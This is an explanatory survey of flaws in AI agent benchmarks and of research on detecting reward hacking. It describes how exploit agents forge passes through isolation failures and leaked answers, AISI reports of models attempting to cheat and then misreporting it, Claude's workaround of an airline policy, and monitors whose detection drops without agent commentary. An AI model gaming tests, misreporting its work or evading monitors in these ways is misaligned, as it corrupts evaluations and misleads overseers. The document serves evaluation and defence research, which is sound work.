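The ten benchmarks covered software engineering, machine learning, command-line work, web browsing, desktop software and network management. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and built a working exploit for every benchmark. It scored near the maximum on nine of them without solving a task. The exploits passed every task in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena, along with 74 of 75 competitions in MLE-bench and 5,000 of 5,030 NetArena queries. The lowest score of the nine was on SkillsBench, where the exploit passed 79 of 88 tasks and missed the others because the required software failed to load, not because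 the verifier blocked it.

WebArena's 812 passes are weaker evidence of what a real model could do than the 500 on SWE-bench Verified. BenchJack replaces the agent's model with a script, and on the WebArena tasks that use a judging model, the same script also answered the calls meant for the judge. An agent under test wouldn't normally write its judge's replies. On SWE-bench Verified, everything happened through the submitted patch.

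AgentBench was the exception, where the exploit passed 300 of 903 tasks, the full set of database questions. The other task types use different scoring code that the exploit couldn't reach, so it scored zero on them. The separate code did not make those tasks secure, though. After a patch closed the database flaw, BenchJack found a different exploit that passed 135 tasks, all in a set about operating systems.

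The table shows where the summary by Wang and colleagues lists each class of fault as a major flaw, meaning one that directly enabled the exploit. The middle column shows how each class fits the distinction between bugs and misspecified objectives.

| Flaw class | Kind of fault | Benchmarks where it was a major flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Isolation | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
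| Trusting untrusted output | Trust | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| Remote code execution into the evaluator | Trust | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Answers shipped with the test | Isolation of information | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| Excessive permissions | Isolation | None |
| Prompt injection into a judging model | Trust | None |
| Weak string matching | Mostly misspecification | WebArena |
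| Evaluation logic gaps | Bug or misspecification | MLE-bench |

### Why a few flaws did most of the damage

The number of flaws in a class is a poor measure of its importance. Most of the 219 flaws fell into four classes: shipped answers, code execution, logic gaps and untrusted output. Isolation failures were less common but were among the main routes to the near-perfect scores.

The reason is that most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A flaw in one task of SWE-bench Verified can raise the score by 0.2 percentage points, while the flaw in how the benchmark collects its test results can raise it from 0 to 100%. The ten benchmarks contain about 8,600 tasks. If each of the 219 flaws had affected just one task, a different one each time, they would have exposed about 2.5% of the total.

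Isolation failures also take less effort to exploit across a benchmark than gaps in individual tasks' checks. To exploit a gap, an agent has to understand the task well enough to see what its checks miss, and it has to do this again for each task. It has to work out an isolation failure only once, and can then forge a pass as easily for a 20-hour project as for a one-line fix. When Wang and colleagues tried patching the benchmarks, the patches mostly failed where the agent and the verifier still shared a machine.

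SWE-bench Pro has had faults in both its shared sandbox and its individual tasks. The sandbox left all 731 tasks open to false passes. Dan and colleagues reviewed the tasks themselves and repaired or retired 480. Only 56 of those fell into the two categories that make a task too easy, 22 because the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests, and 34 because the tests were insufficient. In one of the 34, the tests covered only how a new storage feature handled errors, so a version that never stored anything would pass. Most of the other defects caused correct work to fail, often because a test required a detail that the instructions didn't mention.

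Isolation flaws are ranked as more important because of how far they could inflate a score. For an agent that doesn't cheat, tests that require unstated details matter more, because they can fail the agent however good its work is, while an isolation flaw it doesn't use has no effect on its score.

### How far the percentages can be trusted

The BenchJack paper followed an earlier audit by the same group at the University of California, Berkeley. In April, Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that an exploit agent had scored 100% on five of eight benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth, again without solving any tasks. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld. Wang told Buntz that traditional software development includes fixed stages for thinking about design, and that many current agent benchmarks are built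 without them.

In the later audit, BenchJack passed all of OSWorld's tasks. Unless the benchmark got worse in the meantime, the rise from 73% to 100% came from a better attack. The percentages are therefore minimums, since a more persistent attacker might exploit the tasks that an earlier one did not.

How much the attacker knows also makes a large difference. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks, without letting them read the verifiers' code. The researchers confirmed exploits in 22% of all the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack exploited every task in Terminal-Bench, but it could read the scoring code and look for one exploit that would work on all of them.

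A second experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that access to the code explains much of the gap. On 102 unmodified Terminal-Bench tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23.2% of its attempts to cheat when it couldn't see the verifier and 83.3% when it could. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were 69.9% and 99.3%. Hiding the verifier's code evidently helps, though it lowered the stronger model's success rate much less.

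An audit can also miss flaws, so a benchmark in which BenchJack finds nothing may still have exploitable ones. Zheng and colleagues collected exploits from actual runs on three benchmarks, had people confirm them, and checked whether BenchJack could find the same routes from the task files alone. It recovered between 23% and 94% of the complete routes, depending on the benchmark. Their own system recovered 77% to 100%, though they were comparing their own work with a rival's.

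These audits all measure whether benchmarks can be exploited, not how often models exploit them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether leading models carry out these exploits in normal evaluations, and that some of the exploits might be hard for a model to devise. BenchJack is designed to cheat. It studies the scoring code first and revises its exploit after each failure, whereas an agent in an ordinary evaluation is told to do the task and usually can't see how the verifier works. A 100% exploit rate on SWE-bench Verified therefore doesn't show that any published score on it came from cheating.

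The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 copied some of its SWE-bench answers from the history of the code it was supposed to fix, which the benchmark had left accessible. This is a different flaw from the one that let BenchJack pass all 500 tasks.

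## What goes wrong when the software works but the goal is badly specified?

Better isolation would have prevented several of BenchJack's near-perfect scores, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Such a test may pass work that doesn't do the task or fail work that does. Sometimes the instructions are too vague or contradictory for anyone to know what counts as correct.

### Criteria that accept too much

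Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven fell short on task validity, which requires that only an agent with the ability under test can succeed. Seven fell short on outcome validity, which requires that the verifier report a success only when there was one. All ten fell short on how they reported results. According to the item-by-item scorecards, only Cybench passed every check for both kinds of validity. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. The string is too complex to guess, so an agent that produces it has almost certainly broken in, unless the string leaked.

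These totals mix serious faults with trivial ones, so the individual cases are more informative. SWE-Lancer failed on task validity because an agent can overwrite the tests, whereas MLE-bench failed because its prompt doesn't give the versions of Python and PyTorch. Passing isn't conclusive either, since MLE-bench passed on outcome validity, yet BenchJack later got credit for nearly all of the benchmark's competitions without solving any.

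In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up or changes bookings under a written policy. The verifier compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left. Of the 50 tasks, 19 (38%) are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent therefore scored 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. The do-nothing agent would have kept its score even under a measure that requires success on every repeated attempt, because it behaves the same way each time. Another trivial agent, which put the whole database into its reply, scored 40%.

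Comparing databases was still a sensible choice, since an agent's own claims prove little. *𝜏³-Bench*, an announcement from Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, gives this reason for using the same approach in a newer test, which checks the database updates and not "how polished or convincing the conversation sounds". The approach works well when a booking ought to change, but when nothing should change, it can't distinguish a deliberate refusal from a misunderstanding or from silence. The software wasn't to blame. According to the checklist scorecard, τ-bench reset its database between runs, kept agents out of the file system and had no known vulnerabilities.

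KernelBench combines a weak criterion with a coding error. Agents must write kernels, which are small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. Each kernel must give the same results as the standard version but run faster. The verifier runs the new kernel and a reference version from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on random inputs and compares the outputs. This method, called fuzz testing, is an understandable choice because the reference is trustworthy and a computer can generate as many inputs as needed.

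However, the generator varied only the numbers in the inputs, not the inputs' shape or arrangement in memory. Zhu and colleagues describe a kernel that adds up partial results from many parallel threads. If there are more threads than values, the kernel reads memory that nothing has filled in, but KernelBench graded the kernel as correct. In some tasks, random numbers couldn't reveal an error. One task takes the mean of a softmax, which rescales a list of $n$ numbers so that they add up to 1. The mean is therefore always $1/n$, whatever the inputs, so matching outputs aren't evidence that the kernel did the calculation.

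To estimate the effect, the researchers sampled three kernels for each task at the benchmark's first level. They had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws and write tests to expose them, checked those tests by hand, and ran them on a larger published collection of kernels. They found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. This figure depends on a fairly strict definition of "correct". Tuning a kernel to one input shape is legitimate optimization if nobody will use it on another shape, but a kernel that reads uninitialized memory is harder to defend.

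Because of a coding error, KernelBench ran the reference kernel first, in the same process, and left the correct results in memory where a submitted kernel might read them. Clearing the memory would fix this, but the random inputs would still be a weak test.

SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the software projects themselves. Developers write such tests to confirm their own fix, so a wrong fix can still pass. One task is to correct how a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a Python charting library, handles missing data. The test data has missing values in the same rows of both columns, x and y. IBM SWE-1.0, a coding agent, submitted a patch that removes the missing values from each column separately and then raises an error if the columns have different lengths. In the test the lengths always match, so the patch passed. A user whose data lacked only an x value would still get an error.

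An agent can pass a coding task without resolving the reported problem, which looks like a mistake a human programmer might make. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this was possible on about 5% of the tasks in SWE-benchVerified. It inflated agents' scores by 2.3%, enough to change some leaderboard positions.

A judging model can accept wrong answers in less predictable ways. Designers use one because people can phrase a correct answer in many ways, and text matching would reject some of them. One WebArena question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the judge accepted the reply.

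### Tests that reject correct work

Flawed tests can make scores too low as well as too high. In SWE-bench Verified, the biggest problem found so far is that the tests reject correct solutions.

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems, which made those problems extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

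In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required implementation details that weren't in the description. One problem is to improve pylint, a tool that analyzes Python code. The human fix happened to include a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the tests stop with an error before they check anything.

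In another 18.8% of problems, the tests were too broad and checked for behavior that the description didn't ask for. For example, one problem from the mathematics library sympy comes from a code change that fixed three faults in one function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of problems had miscellaneous faults.

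The tests were fine for their original purpose, since the pylint developers had just written the function and knew its name. To create SWE-bench Verified, three experts had also independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems for this kind of mismatch, and only 500 made it into the final set.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* correctly reported that the tests reject good solutions, but applied the percentage to the whole benchmark. The true share could well be higher than 16.4%, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems, but those are unlikely to be as bad because o3 solved them reliably.

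This way of choosing problems also limited the errors the audit could find. OpenAI audited problems that o3 struggled with, which are likely to include tests that reject correct work, because those tests make models fail. It left out the problems o3 passed, where tests that accept incorrect work are more likely to be found. The audit therefore provides strong evidence that SWE-bench Verified rejects correct solutions but little evidence of how often it accepts incorrect ones, though the seaborn case shows that it does both.

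A test can be unfair if it checks for a requirement that nobody could infer from the task description, yet a model that saw the fix in training may pass it easily. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly request. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

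In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents judged 200 tasks broken, with a researcher making the final decision. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Dan and colleagues had repaired or retired 480 of the 731, so they evidently set a lower threshold for intervening.

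The human engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Perhaps wrongly accepted solutions are harder to spot than wrongly rejected ones, since they leave no error message to investigate.

Tasks counted as broken here can still be passed. The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%, so if about 30% of them are broken, at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

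### Wrong answer keys

An answer key can also be wrong. BIRD tests whether a system can turn a question in plain English into a database query. The verifier runs the submitted query and a reference query, and compares what they return. This is better than comparing the text of the queries, because differently written queries can return the same correct result. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found widespread errors in a smaller version of the benchmark, even though BIRD's references went through double-blind annotation followed by expert review.

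Using another group's corrections, Zhu and colleagues put the share of incorrect reference queries at 11.65%, and suggested a way to adjust scores for it. If a fraction $e$ of the references is wrong and a system's measured success rate is $p_0$, their estimate of the true rate is

$$\mu = (1-e)\,p_0 + e\,(1-p_0) = e + (1-2e)\,p_0.$$

The formula assumes that a wrong reference answer always reverses the verdict, so that a system marked wrong was actually right and vice versa. It lowers the top system's score from 74.9% to about 69%, which is plausible, but it also raises the score of the weakest system, an older model called T5-Base, from 6.3% to about 16%. That is hard to believe, because a weak model that fails a question with a faulty reference answer probably got it wrong anyway. The formula helps show how uncertain the scores are, but correcting them properly requires someone to review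 the questions.

τ-bench has the same trouble. Its airline tasks pass agents for doing nothing, and they also fail some agents for doing the right thing. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a university leaderboard for agents, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or specification. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers the remaining 26, lists the kinds of problem. Some keys contain the wrong passenger details or a value of the wrong data type. These are closer to coding errors, because the file doesn't contain what its author meant. Other keys contradict the policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy says it must not cancel. The checklist had given τ-bench credit for a manual check of its answers, on the strength of the original paper's description of one.

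A wrong answer key does a lot of damage when the grade depends on the contents of a database. *SABER* (2025) analyzed τ-bench runs and separated actions that change data, such as cancelling a booking, from those that only look something up. Each additional deviation in the number of data-changing actions cut the odds of success on airline tasks by between 55% and 92%. If the key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent that follows the policy counts as deviating. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on designing better agent benchmarks, mentions dozens of invalid τ-bench tasks that a corrected release, τ-Bench Verified, fixes.

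Judging models also reject correct work. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical document released with the model, describes an example from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research agents in which a model grades the answers. Correct answers were failing, so Anthropic rewrote the grader's instructions and regraded existing GPT-5 transcripts. GPT-5's score on the same answers rose from 70.12% to 72.89%.

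False fails can also occur when the criterion is sound. OSWorld's browser tasks used live websites, and the verifier checked for particular elements on their pages. When the sites changed their layout, addresses or functions, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section broke, and the score of the leading open-source agent was 28 points too low. The designers' definition of success was still right, and frozen copies of the pages would have kept the tasks working.

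### Instructions that leave the task open

OpenAI used the term wide tests in its February audit and renamed the category "underspecified prompts" in July. Both names are fair, because the same mismatch can be described as tests that check too much or instructions that leave something out. Someone could fix the sympy problem by deleting the tests for the two unmentioned faults or by mentioning those faults in the instructions.

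Other instructions have more than one reasonable meaning. For example, a BIRD question asks for the name, independence year and surface area of "the country with the smallest population". If several countries tie, one correct query returns all of them and another returns only one, but the verifier accepts only the interpretation the annotator happened to choose.

Instructions can also be impossible to follow. In τ-bench, 19 airline tasks are impossible by design, and the agent should refuse them. Princeton HAL found other tasks that are impossible by accident because they involve dates that have already passed. The two kinds may look much alike to the agent, but the correct answer is a refusal for the tasks designed to be impossible and, according to the answer key, a booking for those with past dates.

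A recent dispute concerns τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its airline doesn't allow changes to flights booked in basic economy, the cheapest class. Anthropic found that when simulated customers asked for such changes, Claude Opus 4.5 looked for ways around the rule and found two. One was to cancel the booking and make a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a modification. The other was to use a rule that lets passengers in any class change cabin. Claude moved the customer up to a class whose flights can be changed, then changed the flights. It could also move the customer back down afterward. In some of these runs, its reasoning expressed sympathy for the customer, in one case after a death in the family.

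The verifier accepted only a refusal, so it counted these runs as failures. Claude kept to the wording of the policy and lost points, so this was not reward hacking in the broad sense.

Anthropic described the behavior in two different ways. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" and said it had failed because the benchmark didn't account for it. The announcement also acknowledged that finding a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The system card described the same route as a loophole that conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* noted that the card doesn't make clear what Anthropic thinks of the behavior.

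Both descriptions have some merit. The upgrade costs the customer more, and an airline that charges extra for flexible tickets might be happy to sell one. That defense is weaker if the agent then moves the customer back to basic economy, because the customer ends up with a changed basic economy booking, which the rule was supposed to prevent. Which description fits better depends on why the airline restricts these tickets, and because the airline is fictional, only the people who wrote the test could explain that.

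After Anthropic reworded the policy to state that it was meant to rule out any path to a modification, Claude stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the original runs measured how Claude reads an ambiguous rule rather than whether it follows a clear one. Either could be worth measuring, but the score didn't distinguish them.

Anthropic prepared a corrected version of the airline tasks, which also fixed other setup and grading problems. Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% on it, compared with 70.1% on the original (a footnote in the card gives 67.9%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 70% to 77.4%. These totals don't show how much of the gain came from the loopholes. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because its own model had lost points on the original test. But Sierra later corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in its tasks, using several fixes from Anthropic and many from an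 audit by Amazon.

### Why isolation would not have helped

A perfect sandbox, with a verifier that no agent could see or influence, would not have prevented these failures. The do-nothing agent would still have scored 38%, because it never touched anything. The seaborn patch would have passed in a clean container, and the 53-minute answer would have reached the judge through the proper channel. Claude used only the booking tools that the airline's agent was supposed to have. Isolation would have dealt with the results left in KernelBench's memory and with SWE-Lancer's editable tests, but those are implementation bugs.

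Isolation can make things worse when tests reject correct work. SWE-bench hides its tests so that agents can't write code to fit them, which means the task description has to contain every requirement the tests enforce. An agent that could read the pylint tests would at least learn that they require a function called `get_annotation`. A sandbox also can't remove what a model learned in training, so GPT-5.2 could recall `edit_only` without a network connection.

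## Can the records of a run show which kind of exploit took place?

An audit like BenchJack's can show that a task is exploitable, but not whether an agent exploited it in a particular run. The telecom task on Terminal-Bench 3 gave full reward both to an agent that copied the answers and to one that did the work. Keeping or discarding every score on that task would misjudge one of those runs, so an evaluator needs evidence about each run.

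Agents can also exploit a flaw to different degrees, since an agent may try and fail, or succeed but gain nothing. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found runs in which Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in a project's history, which could have contained the answer. It never opened the change that fixed the issue it was working on, though in one run it found later edits to tests related to that issue. Whether that counts as using the flaw depends on how much those edits helped, which is hard to tell even from the whole transcript.

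### A corpus of labeled runs

To study exploit use directly, Zheng and colleagues started with more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench, and ClawsBench, which tests office-assistant agents in simulated workspaces. They selected 456 runs for which the task files, the agent's actions, the result and the verifier's records were all preserved. Three annotators reviewed each run independently. The benchmarks' own labels could not replace this review because benchmarks differ on whether a failed exploit, or an honest solution that follows an abandoned exploit, counts as reward hacking.

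The annotators found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 runs and divided it into 419 episodes. An episode is one causal route, so ten tries of the same trick in a run count as one episode. Eighty runs contained more than one episode.

The resulting share, 69%, isn't a base rate, although the paper cites it as confirming the scale of the problem. Zheng and colleagues chose the runs, and the corpus includes both naturally occurring exploits and ones that researchers elicited. Dividing 314 by 31,000 gives about 1%, but that is no better an estimate, because nobody labeled the excluded runs.

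The corpus is more useful for comparing kinds of exploit. On Terminal-Bench 3, which supplied 252 of the 314 runs, the exploits were mostly semantic shortcuts, in which the accepted evidence didn't mean what the benchmark intended, or control over files or settings that belonged to the verifier. SkillsBench episodes split between semantic shortcuts and access to protected material. On ClawsBench nearly all were access to protected material, because its simulated services keep data that the agent isn't supposed to see. Whether agents mostly exploit bugs or weak criteria therefore depends on the benchmark.

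In 110 episodes, one flaw let the agent in and another produced the score. In 106 of those, the two flaws broke different conditions of the I1 to I7 scheme. Most often, the agent gained control of something the verifier trusted, and the harness then read the score from an untrusted place or counted a failure as a pass. About a quarter of the episodes can therefore be correctly classified as either of two kinds of exploit.

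The exploits usually came after some legitimate work. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that neither inspecting the starting environment nor checking the final answer would catch the exploit.

### What the transcript leaves out

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether BenchShield, their monitoring system, could distinguish a flaw that was only exposed from one the agent had used. They picked 60 tasks whose files alone couldn't show whether the agent was responsible. For each task, they planned a run of its reference solution, a run by a live agent guided along an honest route past an exposed flaw, and a replay of a known exploit. Of the 180 planned runs, 36 were impossible or would not start, which left 144.

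BenchShield collects records from the harness and sandbox as well as from the agent. These records cover which files the agent could reach, what the verifier received and where the score came from. Several language models also answer narrow questions, such as what a submitted file does, but their answers can't alter the recorded events.

| Type of run | Clean | Flaw exposed, not used | Agent violation | No verdict |
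|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution, no exposed flaw | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent, exposed flaw | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 of the 144 runs (87.5%), and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were right. It never labeled an exploit as clean, but it wrongly flagged three honest agents. The reference solutions were probably easier to judge. Excluding them, 87 of 92 verdicts were right, and the remaining 18 runs received no verdict.

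For comparison, a language model judged each run from the task, the agent's side of the run and the final result, without any records from the harness. It was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that the transcript doesn't contain enough information. That can't be the whole explanation, because a detector that guessed at random would still be right half the time. Perhaps the model and the annotators had different standards for failed attempts, or the sample included many runs whose transcripts suggest the wrong label. The 36% also comes from a separate sample, drawn from 26 tasks, so the gap between it and 96% is a poor measure of how much the extra records help.

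The case for those records holds even without the 36% figure, because a transcript doesn't show what the harness passed to the verifier or where the harness read the score from. If an agent edits the tests in the library task, the transcript looks the same whether or not the harness later restores the originals.

Zheng and colleagues' annotators often needed the verifier's source code to tell which exploit attempts could affect the result, the outcome records to tell whether one had, and the task's configuration to tell whether the environment had made the exploit possible. In 43% of cases, they couldn't match the exploit to any of their defined enabling conditions. About half of those cases were attempts that relied on a feature of the workspace that the verifier ignored, which the annotators could tell only because the verifier and reward records had survived.

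Even a complete log of the agent's actions may not contain the violation, because it can happen later, when the submitted program runs. In one task, the agent had to write a program that judges whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. It submitted a program that stored the visible examples and could get the expected verdict from the software running it. Another task asked for the movements of a two-legged robot, and the agent submitted a program that made the simulated robot almost weightless before the verifier checked the physics.

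Both agents had only written files in their own workspaces, including the ones they were supposed to submit. The forbidden step came later, when the verifier ran the submission. An auditing model caught both exploits by comparing the submitted files and their edit history with a statement of what the task was meant to test. The robot program's history was especially strong evidence, because one revision repaired the code that tampered with the robot and left the movement planner alone, which is hard to explain as an accident.

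### Transcript reviews by CAISI and AISI

Most evaluators have archives of transcripts but no records like BenchShield's. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the center searched its archive. Three language models received each transcript, along with a list of known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

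Successful cheating was rare. Hamin and Edelman estimated that it occurred in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, where agents found published solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate was 0.1% for looking up newer versions of the code and 0.2% for getting around the tests. The highest rate, 4.8%, was on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. Agents had to exploit a specific known weakness, but the scoring checked only for an effect on the server, so some agents overloaded the server instead. The check worked as designed but was too weak, which makes this a misspecified objective. Several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks.

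Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess a hidden string on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed right. Models also edited tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits had no effect.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the models reviewing transcripts struggled to infer whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the score too. The models also raised false alarms on capture-the-flag exercises until they had the intended solution, and clearer task rules reduced false alarms further. They needed the solution and the rules to judge a run, although neither is a record of the run.

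The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to review both the reasoning and the actions of agents in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%. This rate isn't comparable with CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench, because CAISI's percentages count successes. Both institutes warn that their tools may have missed cases.

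AISI also asked the models what they had done. The models didn't reliably mention their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was little better as evidence, because it often didn't discuss the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the cheating action.

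*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), a study with AISI co-authors, compared model reviewers with human ones. The team built separate detectors for leaked answers, guessable answers, unclear answer formats and tool failures. Tool failures are mostly implementation bugs and unclear formats are mostly misspecification, so the study comes close to testing whether a transcript shows which kind of fault occurred.

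With GPT-5.4 as the reviewer, the detectors caught 93% of the transcripts in which people had confirmed a guessable answer, 70% of those with leaked answers, 74% of those with tool failures and 25% of those with unclear formats. The figure for tool failures has a very wide margin of error (42% to 100%), and the other published scores imply that only about one in six tool-failure flags was right. Commands often fail in ordinary work, and the reviewer often couldn't tell which failures the designers had intended. For example, CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, leaves software packages uninstalled on purpose, but the reviewers treated this as a fault. Mohl and colleagues add that transcript review cannot find a flaw in the scoring or the environment that never appears in the transcript.

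### Terminal Wrench and TRACE

Ordinary runs yield few confirmed exploits, so some researchers produce them deliberately. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) instructed models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. They confirmed that 331 tasks were exploitable and published 3,632 exploit runs by three models, with 2,352 honest runs for comparison.

The dataset labels each exploit by strategy, and a run can have several labels. The most common label, applied to 2,243 runs, is for solutions that pass the tests but contain no real logic. Agents fabricated the expected output in 1,071 runs and replaced or altered system programs in 428. Solutions without real logic suggest weak tests, and altered system programs suggest poor isolation, but a strategy doesn't identify the flaw. An agent can fabricate an output because it found the answer key or because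 the tests check very little.

Bercovich and colleagues also measured how much a monitor depends on the agent's commentary. GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, gave each run a suspicion score. With the full transcript, a randomly chosen exploit scored higher than a randomly chosen honest run about 97% of the time. With only the agent's actions and their results, the figure fell to 92%. The practical loss was larger: at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, the monitor caught 82% of exploits with the commentary and 44% without it.

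A third version, also a rewrite, removed explicit talk of hacking but kept the technical commentary. Detection then fell most for overly simple methods that happened to pass and for solutions that followed the instructions literally. These exploits are the closest to misspecified objectives and look the most like normal work.

These results are far better than 36%, so transcripts clearly carry some information. But the results probably overstate the monitor's ability. The exploits came from agents instructed to cheat and the honest runs from agents without that instruction, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) notes that the agents' reasoning in the full version still refers to the instruction. A monitor could score well partly by recognizing those references.

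In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had a model write the runs. Their dataset, TRACE, contains 517 synthetic conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them free of reward hacking. Three software engineers checked the model's output and accepted about 81% of it.

The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged conversations one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Macro F1 averages performance on the hacked and honest conversations and penalizes both misses and false alarms. The paper calls this score a detection rate and at one point wrongly describes it as the share of hacks found. When judging conversations one at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest one as a hack, but it missed most of the hacks.

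Detectors were good at identifying manipulated tests and poor at identifying what Deshpande and colleagues call semantic hacks, which a reader can recognize only by understanding the context, whatever flaw made them possible. This division differs from the one between bugs and misspecified objectives, because the semantic group includes leaked information and misuse of tools, which Zheng and colleagues would mostly treat as structural.

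### Planted flaws

An evaluator who plants a flaw knows what kind it is and can set up the environment to record its use. Roth, Samanta and colleagues did this with a collection of text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026). They placed each game inside a simulated file system and planted up to two flaws. In single-player games, these were a hidden file containing the solution and a bug in the game's rules. In two-player games, the agent could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Software flags each use, so nobody has to interpret a transcript.

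Across 12 models and 21 games, agents used a planted flaw in 17.2% of sequences of three games, averaged over the four kinds of flaw. The rate was 34.8% for the rule bugs and 12.7% for the hidden solutions. A model's use of one kind of flaw was a poor predictor of its use of the others. GPT-5.4 mini never opened a hidden solution but triggered the rule bugs in 40% of sequences. Accidental triggers may explain part of that difference. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the planted bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which a weak player might do by mistake.

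*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. Each environment contained a folder with the reference solution and the tests, and the system logged every access to those files. Without any warning, agents opened them in between 23% and 48% of runs, depending on the model. The researchers call the log "sound but not complete" because every flag corresponds to a real access, but an agent that exploits some other weakness counts as honest.

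Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, much earlier than in Zheng and colleagues' corpus, where the median first attempt came 60% of the way through. Some of the difference may be because a planted folder is easy to find. Zheng and colleagues also record reconnaissance separately from the first attempt, whereas in the file log the first access counts as the exploit. Reconnaissance started early in their runs too.

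### Curiosity, memory and intent

Planted flaws don't settle whether opening a file is already an exploit. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity rather than to cheat. They give two reasons to suspect intent in their games: some models recognized the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and a model that had used a flaw once almost always used it again. Such reasoning is good evidence where it exists, but repetition is weaker evidence because an agent that thinks it is allowed to use a file will also keep using it.

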